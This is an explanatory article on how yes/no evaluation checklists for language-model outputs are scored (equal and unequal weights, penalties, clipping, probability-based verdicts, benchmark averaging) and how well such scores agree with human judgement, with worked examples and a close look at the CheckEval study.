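# Weighted and unweighted scoring of evaluation checklists, and how well the scores agree with human judgement

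## What is a checklist score, and what does it mean for it to agree with people?

A checklist evaluation grades a text by asking yes/no questions about it and combining the answers into one number. A language model usually answers the questions. Researchers use the scores to rank AI models, to choose among several drafts of a response, and as the reward when they train a model on tasks that have no answer key. In each case the score is used in place of a person's judgement, so it matters how often the two agree.

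The use of language models for this kind of grading has grown quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of papers used a language model as an evaluator. In 2025, 46% did, slightly more than the 43% that used human evaluators. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used a model this way compared its grades with human ones.

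### A five-item example

Suppose a tenant asks a language model for a polite email of under 60 words, telling the landlord, Mr Osei, that the boiler stopped working on Monday and asking for a repair by Friday. The model writes: "Dear Mr Osei, I hope you are well. The boiler in my flat stopped working on Monday and I have no hot water. Could you please look into it when you have a moment? Many thanks, Dana." A checklist for this request might look like this:

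| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Does the email address Mr Osei by name? | 1 |
| Does it say that the boiler stopped working on Monday? | 1 |
| Does it ask for a repair by Friday? | 0 |
| Is it polite? | 1 |
| Is it under 60 words long? | 1 |

Each question is a *criterion*, an item that a response either meets or fails. The language model that answers the questions is the *judge*, and its answer on one criterion is a *verdict*, usually 1 for met and 0 for not met. The *unweighted score* is the share of criteria met, here 4/5 = 0.8. It is the average of the verdicts, so every criterion counts equally, whereas a *weighted score* lets some criteria count more than others. In a *direct rating*, the judge reads the request and the response without a checklist and gives one overall grade, such as 3 out of 5, or picks the better of two responses.

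Many papers call the checklist a *rubric*, especially when its criteria carry weights. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly. They also count a single overall judgement and a set of separately graded qualities as rubrics, and call the yes/no kind "atomic".

Dana's email gets 0.8 although it leaves out the deadline, which may be the part she cared about most, so a human reader might well give it a lower score.

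### Why not just ask for a grade from 1 to 5?

The share of criteria met became a standard score with *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well models follow instructions. It broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions and reported the proportion that a model satisfied. The marking was strict, so when one instruction asked for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, a single two-sentence review was enough for a "no" on the corresponding question. Newer benchmarks such as *MARCA* (2026), which tests web search in English and Portuguese, still divide the number of satisfied items by the total.

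Qin and colleagues wanted to improve on grading responses from 1 to 5. A 4 meant a mostly accurate response with slight errors or minor omissions, and a 3 meant one that lacked critical details or contained inaccuracies. Dana's email could get either grade, depending on whether the reader considers the deadline minor. To see how much this matters, Qin and colleagues had three experts score five models' responses to 50 instructions with both grades and a checklist, then worked out which response in each pair each expert had scored higher. Agreement among the experts was 0.284 with grades and 0.532 with the checklist, on a scale (Fleiss' kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. This is a large difference, though it comes from a small sample. The experts also always graded first, so they already knew the responses when they used the checklist, which may have helped them agree a little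 more.

Language models also have trouble using rating scales. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, suspect that different judges use neighbouring grades such as 3 and 4 differently because the grades are not clearly distinguished. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, gives a similar explanation. When its judges graded a few abstract qualities with nothing fixed to compare against, the correlation between judges was only 0.35. It rose to 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question, though *OpenBioRQ* leaves agreement with human experts to later work. A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 graded on a 10-point scale. When compared with human grades, GPT-4's grades fell into only three distinguishable groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

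### Measures of agreement

Scores and human ratings are rarely on the same scale. In an example from Lee and colleagues, people gave a chatbot's reply the top mark of 3 for naturalness, a direct rating gave it 2 out of 5, and a checklist gave it 0.88, or seven yeses out of eight. So researchers mostly check whether the scores and the human ratings rise and fall together over many responses. They commonly use three measures of this, which all range from −1 to 1.

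*Pearson's* correlation measures how close the relation comes to a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets of marks divided by the product of their standard deviations. *Spearman's* is the same calculation on ranks instead of marks. *Kendall's* is the number of pairs of responses that the score and the people put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of possible pairs.

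Say people give four responses the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a checklist gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The order is identical, so Spearman and Kendall are both 1. Pearson is 0.89, because the last jump is larger than the others and the points don't lie on a straight line. If the checklist instead swaps the middle two responses, five of the six pairs are still in the right order. Kendall is then (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 and Spearman is 0.80. Kendall is lower for the same mistake, which is a reason not to compare a Kendall figure in one paper with a Spearman figure in another. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, added one extreme point to a noisy set of scores and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.82 for Kendall.

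None of the three measures detects a judge that is uniformly too harsh. If it marks everything one point below the human grade, the correlation is still perfect. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore tested 54 judges in two ways. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 also matched human annotators item by item about as well as the annotators matched each other.

Often there are no human marks at all, only a record of which of two responses somebody preferred. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of such pairs in which the preferred response also has the higher score. When the two scores are equal, the usual convention is half credit, as in Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, and in *JudgmentBench* (2026). With four pairs:

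| Pair | Score of the preferred response | Score of the other | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The accuracy is 2.5/4 = 0.625, and tossing a coin would give 0.5 on average. When there are no ties, Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so an accuracy of *a* corresponds to a correlation of *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) points out.

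*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) instead counts ties as errors, which would lower the accuracy in the example above to 0.50. Leaving out the tied pair, D, would raise it to 0.67. The choice matters for checklists because five equally weighted criteria allow only six different scores, so ties are frequent. Unequal weights break many of those ties. If ties count as errors, a scoring rule can improve its expected accuracy just by breaking them at random. For example, a coin toss on pair D would raise it from 0.50 to 0.625. With half credit, breaking ties at random doesn't change the expected accuracy.

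People also rate some outputs as tied. In one of the translation language pairs that Deutsch and colleagues studied, 53% of the comparisons were tied in the human scores. They give full credit when a comparison is tied in both the human scores and the scores being tested. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark on redrawing scientific figures, the judge matched 72.4% of the human choices when people picked a winner. When ties were allowed as a third answer, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, depending on how small a gap in the judge's scores counted as a tie.

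The last measure, *Krippendorff's alpha*, is for agreement among several raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If two judges each answer "yes" on 90% of criteria, they would disagree on 18% of them by chance (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If they actually disagree on 15%, their raw agreement is 85%, but alpha is only about 1 − 15/18 = 0.17. Kappa statistics correct for chance in much the same way. Alpha also works with any number of raters, with missing answers and with graded scales. Lee and colleagues use it with different language models as the raters, so there it measures whether the models agree with each other, which they can do while all being wrong in the same direction.

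### Single responses and whole models

The same judge on the same data can have a correlation with human ratings of 0.4 or 0.95, depending on whether single responses or averages are compared. The 0.4 might describe how well the scores tell a better response from a worse one, while the 0.95 might describe how closely the average scores of a dozen models match people's ranking of those models. The correlation for averages is usually much higher because averaging cancels out much of the random error in individual scores.

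Suppose people would score model A's responses 0.05 higher than model B's on every prompt, and the judge's score for each response differs from the human score by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25. On any one prompt, the judge scores A higher only about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging over 400 prompts shrinks the typical error by a factor of 20 (the square root of 400), because the random errors mostly cancel. The judge's average score is then higher for A more than 99% of the time, even though the judge is no more accurate on any single response.

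Averaging doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction. If the judge gives higher scores to long answers, and B's answers gain an extra 0.1 each time because of their length, then adding prompts only makes it more certain that B will get the higher average.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, show both effects on one set of data. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models, and had five judges pick winners without a checklist. The two best judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed only weakly with the individual votes, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30. The judges could declare ties but the sample contained no tied votes, which lowers kappa somewhat. Yet the rankings of the nine models by these two judges each had a Spearman correlation of 0.967 with the human ranking.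 GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05, and its ranking correlated at only 0.22 even after averaging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found the same pattern in ratings of how models behave. For guardedness, the correlation between judges and people rose from 0.60 on single responses to 0.78 when the ratings were averaged for each of the 25 models, but judges and people agreed least about deference at both levels.

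A high correlation over a few models doesn't rule out important mistakes. *FindLink* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.958 between human and judge averages for 12 systems, but people gave one of those systems 3.48 out of 5 and the judge gave it 2.25. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used 1-to-10 scores to compare how three judges ranked 16 models. The judges' rankings correlated with each other at 0.986 on average, but the two judges that agreed least gave only 7 models the same rank, and the three didn't agree on which model was best.

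So how well a judge agrees with people on single responses is only weak evidence of how well it ranks whole models, and vice versa. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked judges by both measures, and the two orders differed substantially. A noisy judge can be good enough for a leaderboard if it is unbiased, but a judge used to pick the better of two drafts needs to agree with people on single responses.

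### People disagree with each other

No score can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. Suppose that for every pair of responses 80% of people prefer the same one. A score that always rates the majority's choice higher will match a randomly chosen person's vote 80% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible. Two randomly chosen people will agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An accuracy of 75% against single votes might look mediocre, but here it would be close to the limit.

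The limit depends on the task. In *Judge's Verdict*, the human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80. In *JudgmentBench*, agreement between an annotator and the consensus of the rest was 66.2%. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged the look of images. All five made the same choice on 42.4% of pairs, but gave the same 1-to-5 grade to only 5.7% of images. Part of that gap arises because annotators had five grades to choose from, but only three possible answers when comparing a pair.

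The 80% example also explains how a judge can agree with people better than people agree with each other, a result that is less impressive than it sounds. *ReFigBench* reports this for its 72.4%. Each person's vote reflects that person's quirks, so comparing two people includes two sets of human quirks, while comparing a judge with one person includes only one. The same applies to comparisons with a group average, where most individual quirks cancel out. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) found that its judge tracked the average of 16 experts better than the experts tracked one another. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge came closer to the average of the other raters than 29 of 36 participants did. The study estimated that the average of about two people would have done as well as the judge.

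With only one human vote per comparison, it can be impossible to tell whether the judge or the voter disagrees with most people. Among comparisons where three judges from different companies all named a winner, Han and Kim found that all three went against the human vote in 15.8%, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have picked a response that most readers would think worse, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

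### Percent and percentage points

With limits like these, differences between scoring methods tend to be small, and reporting them as relative improvements can make them look bigger. *Not All Criteria Matter*, by Yang and colleagues, compares ways of weighting a checklist. On one benchmark, accuracy rises from 0.583 to 0.612, which the paper reports as an improvement of 5.08% relative to the starting value. The absolute gain is 2.9 percentage points, or about three more correct pairs in every hundred. The headline figure of "up to 5.79%" is a rise from 0.720 to 0.762, which is 4.2 points.

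## How are the answers turned into a single score?

Most schemes add up the verdicts, but in some the judge sees the whole checklist and gives an overall score. The additive schemes differ in how much each criterion counts and in how they handle harmful content, criteria that don't apply, and uncertain verdicts. These differences can change which of two responses scores higher.

Suppose somebody asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and a judge checks two responses against five criteria. Response A is correct and cites a source, but it is long and abrupt and doesn't mention any uncertainty. Response B is wrong, but it cites a source and is short, friendly and suitably cautious.

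| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cites a source | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| States how uncertain the answer is | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is under 150 words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ends with a friendly close | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Equal and unequal weights

Write *v*₁ to *v*ₙ for the verdicts on *n* criteria, each of them 0 or 1. The unweighted score is their average:

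score = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

A gets 2/5 = 0.40 and B gets 4/5 = 0.80, so the response with the wrong answer wins easily. The weighted score multiplies each verdict by the criterion's weight *w* and divides by the total weight:

score = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Now A gets (5 + 2)/10 = 0.70 and B gets (2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.50. If the other four weights stay the same, A scores higher whenever the correct answer is worth more than 3. B still gets half the marks because adding up the weights lets the criteria it meets make up for the one it fails. This is called *compensation*, and some schemes avoid it by letting one serious failure cap the score.

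Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Whole-number weights have the same effect as repeating criteria in an unweighted checklist. A weight of 5 for "gives the correct answer" and 2 for "cites a source" produces the same score as listing the first five times and the second twice. An unweighted checklist can therefore also give some qualities more weight than others. If three of its criteria are about tone and one is about accuracy, tone counts three times as much as accuracy.

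Published schemes use different ranges of weights. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that search the web and write reports on everyday and professional questions. Annotators gave each of its 4,014 criteria a weight between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1, so the heaviest criterion can count ten times as much as the lightest nonzero one. The judge also sees whether each criterion is labelled "must have" or "nice to have", but the score uses only the numerical weight. The resulting ranking of agents had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with a human ranking, though a single correlation between system rankings can't show how much the weights contributed.

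*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights each criterion by its label, with 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional. This is a much narrower range, and two important criteria together outweigh an essential one. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model writes the checklist and rates each item's importance from 0 to 100.

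In all these schemes, how much a weight affects the score depends on the other weights in the checklist. The 5 for a correct answer is half the total in the rice example, but it would be a tenth on a checklist whose weights added up to 50. Annotators who add many low-weight criteria reduce the share of the high-weight ones, perhaps without meaning to.

### Taking points away

So far the worst thing a response can do is earn nothing. To go further, a checklist can include criteria that describe bad behaviour and give them negative weights. A verdict of 1 on such a criterion means that the bad behaviour is present. The usual formula is:

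score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met, including the negative ones) / (sum of the positive weights only)

Many schemes then *clip* the result, which means that they replace anything below 0 with 0.

Suppose B also recommends leaving the rice on the counter overnight before refrigerating it, and the checklist deducts 4 points for unsafe advice. B's score falls from 0.50 to (5 − 4)/10 = 0.10, while A's score stays at 0.70.

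The denominator leaves out the penalty so that a response with every good quality and no bad ones gets exactly 1. If the denominator included the −4, it would be 6, and A would get 7/6, or 1.17. If it included the penalty as +4, it would be 14, and a flawless response would get only 10/14, or 0.71. The formula can't be used when a checklist has only penalties, because there are no positive weights to divide by. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, handles that case by starting at 1 and subtracting the share of the penalty points that the response incurs.

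HealthBench, OpenAI's well-known benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, includes penalties in its scoring. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 distinct criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some of the criteria for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response earns 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advising the user to text less and call more. It loses 5 for not recommending professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse. So a response can lose points for leaving something out as well as for saying something harmful.

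Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, go through a more serious case. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop and falling blood pressure. They list four criteria, with these verdicts on their own company's medical assistant:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
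| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends factor replacement with specific dosing | +8 | No |

On these four criteria the response scores −10 + 7 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which is −0.12. The first two criteria are yes/no questions that together make a three-level scale. Calling for help at once earns 10 points, doing so late in the response earns 0, and not doing so at all loses 10. With everything else unchanged, the score would be 0.68, 0.28 or −0.12 respectively.

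How much a lost point lowers the score depends on the total points for the positive criteria. Losing ten points lowers the score by 0.40 when that total is 25, but by only 0.10 when it is 100. A dangerous omission therefore lowers the score less on a prompt with many other positive criteria.

Penalties can be used with equal weights. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) counts all applicable criteria equally, but gives 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. A response that meets seven of ten criteria and omits the other three scores 70 out of 100. If it gets those three wrong instead, it scores 55.

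### When to clip

Descriptions of HealthBench differ on when scores are clipped. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, the official procedure lets a single conversation score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations. *InclusionMed* (2026) also clips only the final average on HealthBench Professional, where scores are also adjusted for response length. But the pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues clips the score of every response.

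If one response gets 0.68 and another −0.12, the average is 0.28. Clipping each response's score at zero before averaging turns the −0.12 into 0 and raises the average to 0.34. The gain is largest for models whose responses often score below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues report 0.68 for their assistant on a set of 1,000 especially hard HealthBench conversations, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5. They took the GPT-5 figure from another source. If they clipped each response and that source clipped only the average, some of the gap is due to this difference in clipping.

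Clipping each response's score at 0 also creates ties. Scores of −0.12 and −0.90 both become 0, so they no longer show which response is worse. This hardly matters for a leaderboard of good models, but it does when the scores are used to choose between two bad drafts. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores, arguing that a wrong answer padded with fabrications is misleading as well as unhelpful. Keeping negative scores is better for ranking responses, and anyone who needs a figure between 0 and 1 can still clip the average afterwards.

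### Rewarding the absence of a fault

Another way to avoid negative scores is to reverse each penalty, so that a response earns points for avoiding the fault. Gunjal and colleagues word their "pitfall" criteria this way (for example, "The response avoids misinformation") and give them a weight of 0.9. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts HealthBench's penalties the same way.

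The conversion changes the numbers more than one might expect. Let *P* be the total of the positive weights and *N* the total size of the penalties. If a response's original score is *s*, before any clipping, its converted score is:

converted score = (*P* × *s* + *N*) / (*P* + *N*)

In the rice example, *P* is 10 and *N* is 4. A's score rises from 0.70 to 11/14 = 0.79 and B's rises from 0.10 to 5/14 = 0.36, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.43. A response that met none of the five criteria but gave no unsafe advice would score 4/14 = 0.29 instead of 0.

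The conversion keeps responses to a single prompt in the same order, because a higher *s* always gives a higher converted score, but it can change the order of models once scores are averaged over prompts with different penalties. Suppose model X gets 0.8 on a prompt without penalties and 0.2 on one where *P* and *N* are both 10, while model Y gets 0.5 and 0.6. Y has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.50. Conversion raises the scores on the second prompt to 0.6 for X and 0.8 for Y, which puts X ahead by 0.70 to 0.65. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared models that were successive versions from training, and their order stayed the same. But converted scores are higher, so they aren't directly comparable with ordinary HealthBench scores.

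### Criteria that don't apply

A general checklist may ask about something irrelevant to a particular prompt. The usual solution is to drop that criterion from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), which tests web pages that models generate, does this so that a page doesn't lose marks for lacking a feature it didn't need. If the rice question were so settled that stating uncertainty made no sense, dropping that criterion would reduce the total weight to 9. A would get 7/9 = 0.78 and B, without its unsafe advice, would get 4/9 = 0.44. Counting the criterion as failed would instead give A 0.70 and B 0.40.

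It is riskier to drop a criterion because the judge can't decide. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer "cannot assess", and tell it to reserve this for cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text. Their default is to skip the criterion, but users can choose partial credit or a fail instead. Suppose the judge doesn't know how long rice keeps, and so can't assess the first criterion for either response:

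| Treatment of the first criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Skip it | 2/5 = 0.40 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Give half credit | 4.5/10 = 0.45 | 7.5/10 = 0.75 |
| Count it as failed | 2/10 = 0.20 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

Skipping gives B a perfect score even though its answer is wrong. B scores higher than A under all three treatments because A did better only on correctness, but scoring a fail at least keeps B's result from looking like a success.

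If the judge decides separately for each response which criteria apply, two responses to the same prompt can be scored out of different totals. A vague response may then score higher because it contains less to check. Deciding which criteria apply to the prompt before anyone reads the responses avoids this.

### Verdicts between yes and no

A yes/no verdict hides how close the decision was. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it might write next, and some schemes use these probabilities in place of the verdict:

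verdict = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, the verdict is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. If that is the verdict on A's first criterion, A's weighted score drops from 0.70 to (5 × 0.6 + 2)/10 = 0.50. B also scores 0.50 if it gives no unsafe advice and its verdicts stay at 0 and 1.

The new score uses the judge's probabilities to give the average that one would get by asking the judge the same question many times, without having to ask again. If the judge answered "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, A would get 0.70 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, for an average of 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50. Clipping the score for each answer breaks this equality, because averaging clipped scores doesn't give the same result as clipping the average.

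Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) introduced the ratio in *RocketEval* because they wanted to use small, cheap models as judges, and small models give inconsistent answers. When they asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters the same checklist questions three times, its answers to more than half of them were inconsistent. A single verdict from such a judge is not much better than chance, but a probability near 0.5 at least shows that the verdict is uncertain. Wei and colleagues average the probabilities with equal weights, and they also have a version that learns the weights from human or model ratings. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the same ratio by applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

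Probabilities also break most of the ties that yes/no verdicts produce, which by itself can raise pairwise accuracy where ties count as errors.

The method does little for a judge that is nearly always certain, because the probability score is then practically the same as the ordinary score. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, used the same ratio to check evidence. With Gemma as the judge, between 84% and 99% of the scores were at one of the extremes, and in a sample of judgements the less likely answer typically had a probability of about one in ten billion. The study therefore used the difference of logarithms itself, which still separates such cases. In a checklist, though, one very confident verdict could outweigh the rest of the sum, because the difference has no upper limit.

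A verdict of 0.6 describes the judge's confidence that the response meets the criterion, not how much of the criterion it meets. A judge can be confident that a half-finished list of steps counts as a "no". The score measures degree only if the judge is asked to rate it. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the judge marks each item from 0 to 100, and the item's score is the mean of 25 marks. If a program can check the item exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, the judge's score is averaged with the program's result of 0 or 100. A text with two commas that the judge wrongly gives 80 therefore still scores 40.

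*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses marks from 0 to 4 for all criteria, including penalties. In its example, two positive criteria with weights of 10 and 5 get marks of 4 and 2, which adds up to 50. A penalty with a weight of −10 gets a mark of 3, meaning that the fault is substantially present, and takes away 30. The maximum is 4 × 15 = 60, so the score is 20/60, or 33.3%. A yes/no judge that counted all three criteria as met would also have given 33.3%, from (15 − 10)/15, but one that counted the half-met criterion as failed would have given 0.

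### Three options in one library

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) describes an open-source library that includes several of these rules. The library has ten ready-made methods for producing and scoring checklists, taken from earlier papers, and can report three scores for each response. The "pass rate" is the share of criteria met. The "weighted" score uses importance weights with yes/no verdicts. The "normalized" score follows RocketEval and uses the judge's probabilities. Its name refers to dividing P(yes) by P(yes) + P(no), not to weights.

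With the 0.6 on its first criterion, response A would have a pass rate of 0.40, a weighted score of 0.70 and a normalized score of (0.6 + 1)/5 = 0.32. Six of the ten ready-made methods use the pass rate by default, three use the weighted score and one uses the normalized score. So equal weights are the most common choice in this collection, though ten methods may not represent the field.

### From one prompt to a whole benchmark

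To score a model on a benchmark, most schemes calculate a score for each prompt and take the plain average:

benchmark score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_Q) / *Q*

where *Q* is the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues do this over the 203 tasks in LifeSearch, and HealthBench does it over its conversations. The alternative would be to add up all the points a model earns, but then prompts with long checklists would dominate the result.

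Checklists can differ a lot in length. Wu and colleagues use a benchmark called DRACO, whose 100 research tasks have between 16 and 77 criteria each. Take one task of each size and ignore the weights:

| | Short task (16 criteria) | Long task (77 criteria) | Total points | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 16 met (1.00) | 38 met (0.49) | 54 | 0.75 |
| Model Y | 8 met (0.50) | 47 met (0.61) | 55 | 0.56 |

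Y has more points, although it met only half the criteria on the short task and did modestly better on the long one. Dividing both totals by 93 still leaves Y ahead, 0.59 to 0.58. This pooled share is nevertheless used. InFoBench introduced it, and AutoChecklist reports it next to the plain average.

Pooling can be reasonable if long checklists belong to harder or more valuable tasks. But a checklist can also be long because its author split the requirements into smaller items. Weights make the problem worse, because an annotator who gives most criteria a 0.9 would have almost twice the influence on a raw total as one who mostly gives 0.5, even if they agreed entirely about what matters. Dividing by the total weight within each prompt removes that difference. Gunjal and colleagues do this when they use the scores as training rewards, so that the size of a reward doesn't depend on how many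 criteria a prompt has or how large their weights are.

The plain average gives every prompt equal weight, so a single verdict counts for more on a short checklist. One mistake by the judge changes the score on DRACO's shortest task by 1/16 and on its longest by 1/77. The plain average also gives more weight to subjects with more prompts. DRACO has 20 tasks on finance and 6 on medicine, so finance counts for more than three times as much as medicine in a model's final score.

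## Does an unweighted checklist score agree with people better than a direct rating?

An unweighted checklist score often agrees with people better than a direct rating does, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge and the checklist. In two detailed comparisons from 2025, some judges agreed with people far more when they answered yes/no questions instead of giving a grade, while others hardly changed. The results from 2026 are mixed, and in several tests the direct rating was more accurate.

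### Twelve judges on summaries and chat

Lee and colleagues presented CheckEval at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. They tested it on two datasets with human ratings. SummEval contains summaries of news articles, which people rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat contains chatbot replies, which people rated for coherence, naturalness, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply makes use of a given fact).

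CheckEval has one checklist for each of these qualities and applies it to every text in the dataset. The researchers wrote three to five questions per quality, including one about spelling. GPT-4o then added variations and more specific questions, for example about the spelling of names, and removed questions that overlapped or didn't fit. The final checklists have 20 to 35 questions, and the score is the share of questions answered yes.

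Lee and colleagues compared this with two kinds of direct rating. With G-Eval, the judge gives one grade for each quality. With SEEval, it writes a short explanation first. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four qualities, for seven of the twelve judges:

| Judge | SummEval: G-Eval | SEEval | CheckEval | Topical-Chat: G-Eval | SEEval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
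| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

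(The SEEval results of Mistral-Small and Llama 3.1 8B on Topical-Chat are identical to four decimals for every quality, so one of the two is probably a copying error.)

On SummEval, the average correlation across all twelve judges rose from 0.40 with G-Eval to 0.48 with the checklist. On Topical-Chat, it rose from 0.48 to 0.55. Mistral-Small, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly two thirds of the total gain on SummEval, and the other nine judges gained 0.04 on average. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral-Large, whose direct ratings agreed best with people, gained only 0.01 and 0.03.

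GPT-4o's 0.32 is odd, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 0.45 with the same prompt. Perhaps GPT-4o performed poorly with G-Eval's format. If so, its increase to 0.50 overstates how much a checklist helps a good judge.

On Topical-Chat, the checklist lowered the correlation for Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Small. Qwen's drop came from groundedness, where its correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.48, while its average over the other three qualities rose slightly. People had rated groundedness as 0 or 1, and G-Eval asked the judge for the same, so the direct rating was already a yes/no question. CheckEval replaced that question with 26, and six of the twelve judges did worse on groundedness as a result. But the checklist doesn't always do worse when the human labels are 0 or 1. A third dataset, QAGS, also uses 0 or 1 to label whether a summary is factually consistent, and the checklist had the higher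 Spearman correlation for nine of the twelve judges.

The checklist helped most with good texts. Among summaries that people had rated 3 or higher, the average correlation with human fluency ratings was 0.34 for CheckEval and 0.16 for G-Eval. Among low-rated texts, CheckEval did worse than G-Eval on fluency in SummEval and on groundedness in Topical-Chat. Lee and colleagues suggest that a very poor reply fails almost every question about groundedness, so the score can't distinguish between very poor replies. For fluency, they think the human raters cared more about general readability than about the grammar and formatting errors in the official definition, which the checklist followed closely.

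They also had three people fill in the checklist for 20 of the summaries. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the original human ratings. The judge's errors therefore don't explain all of the remaining gap between checklist scores and ratings, since people who answer the same questions don't fully reproduce the ratings either. The sample is small, and some of the difference must come from having different raters.

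### Agreement between judges is a different matter

CheckEval's most striking result is the increase in agreement among its twelve judge models. Across all twelve, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with CheckEval on SummEval, and from 0.06 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat. The paper's headline figure is an average rise of 0.45, which matches the mean over the groups of judges it compares, such as large models and GPT models. Fleiss' kappa, the study's other statistic, rose less, from 0.19 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.34 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat.

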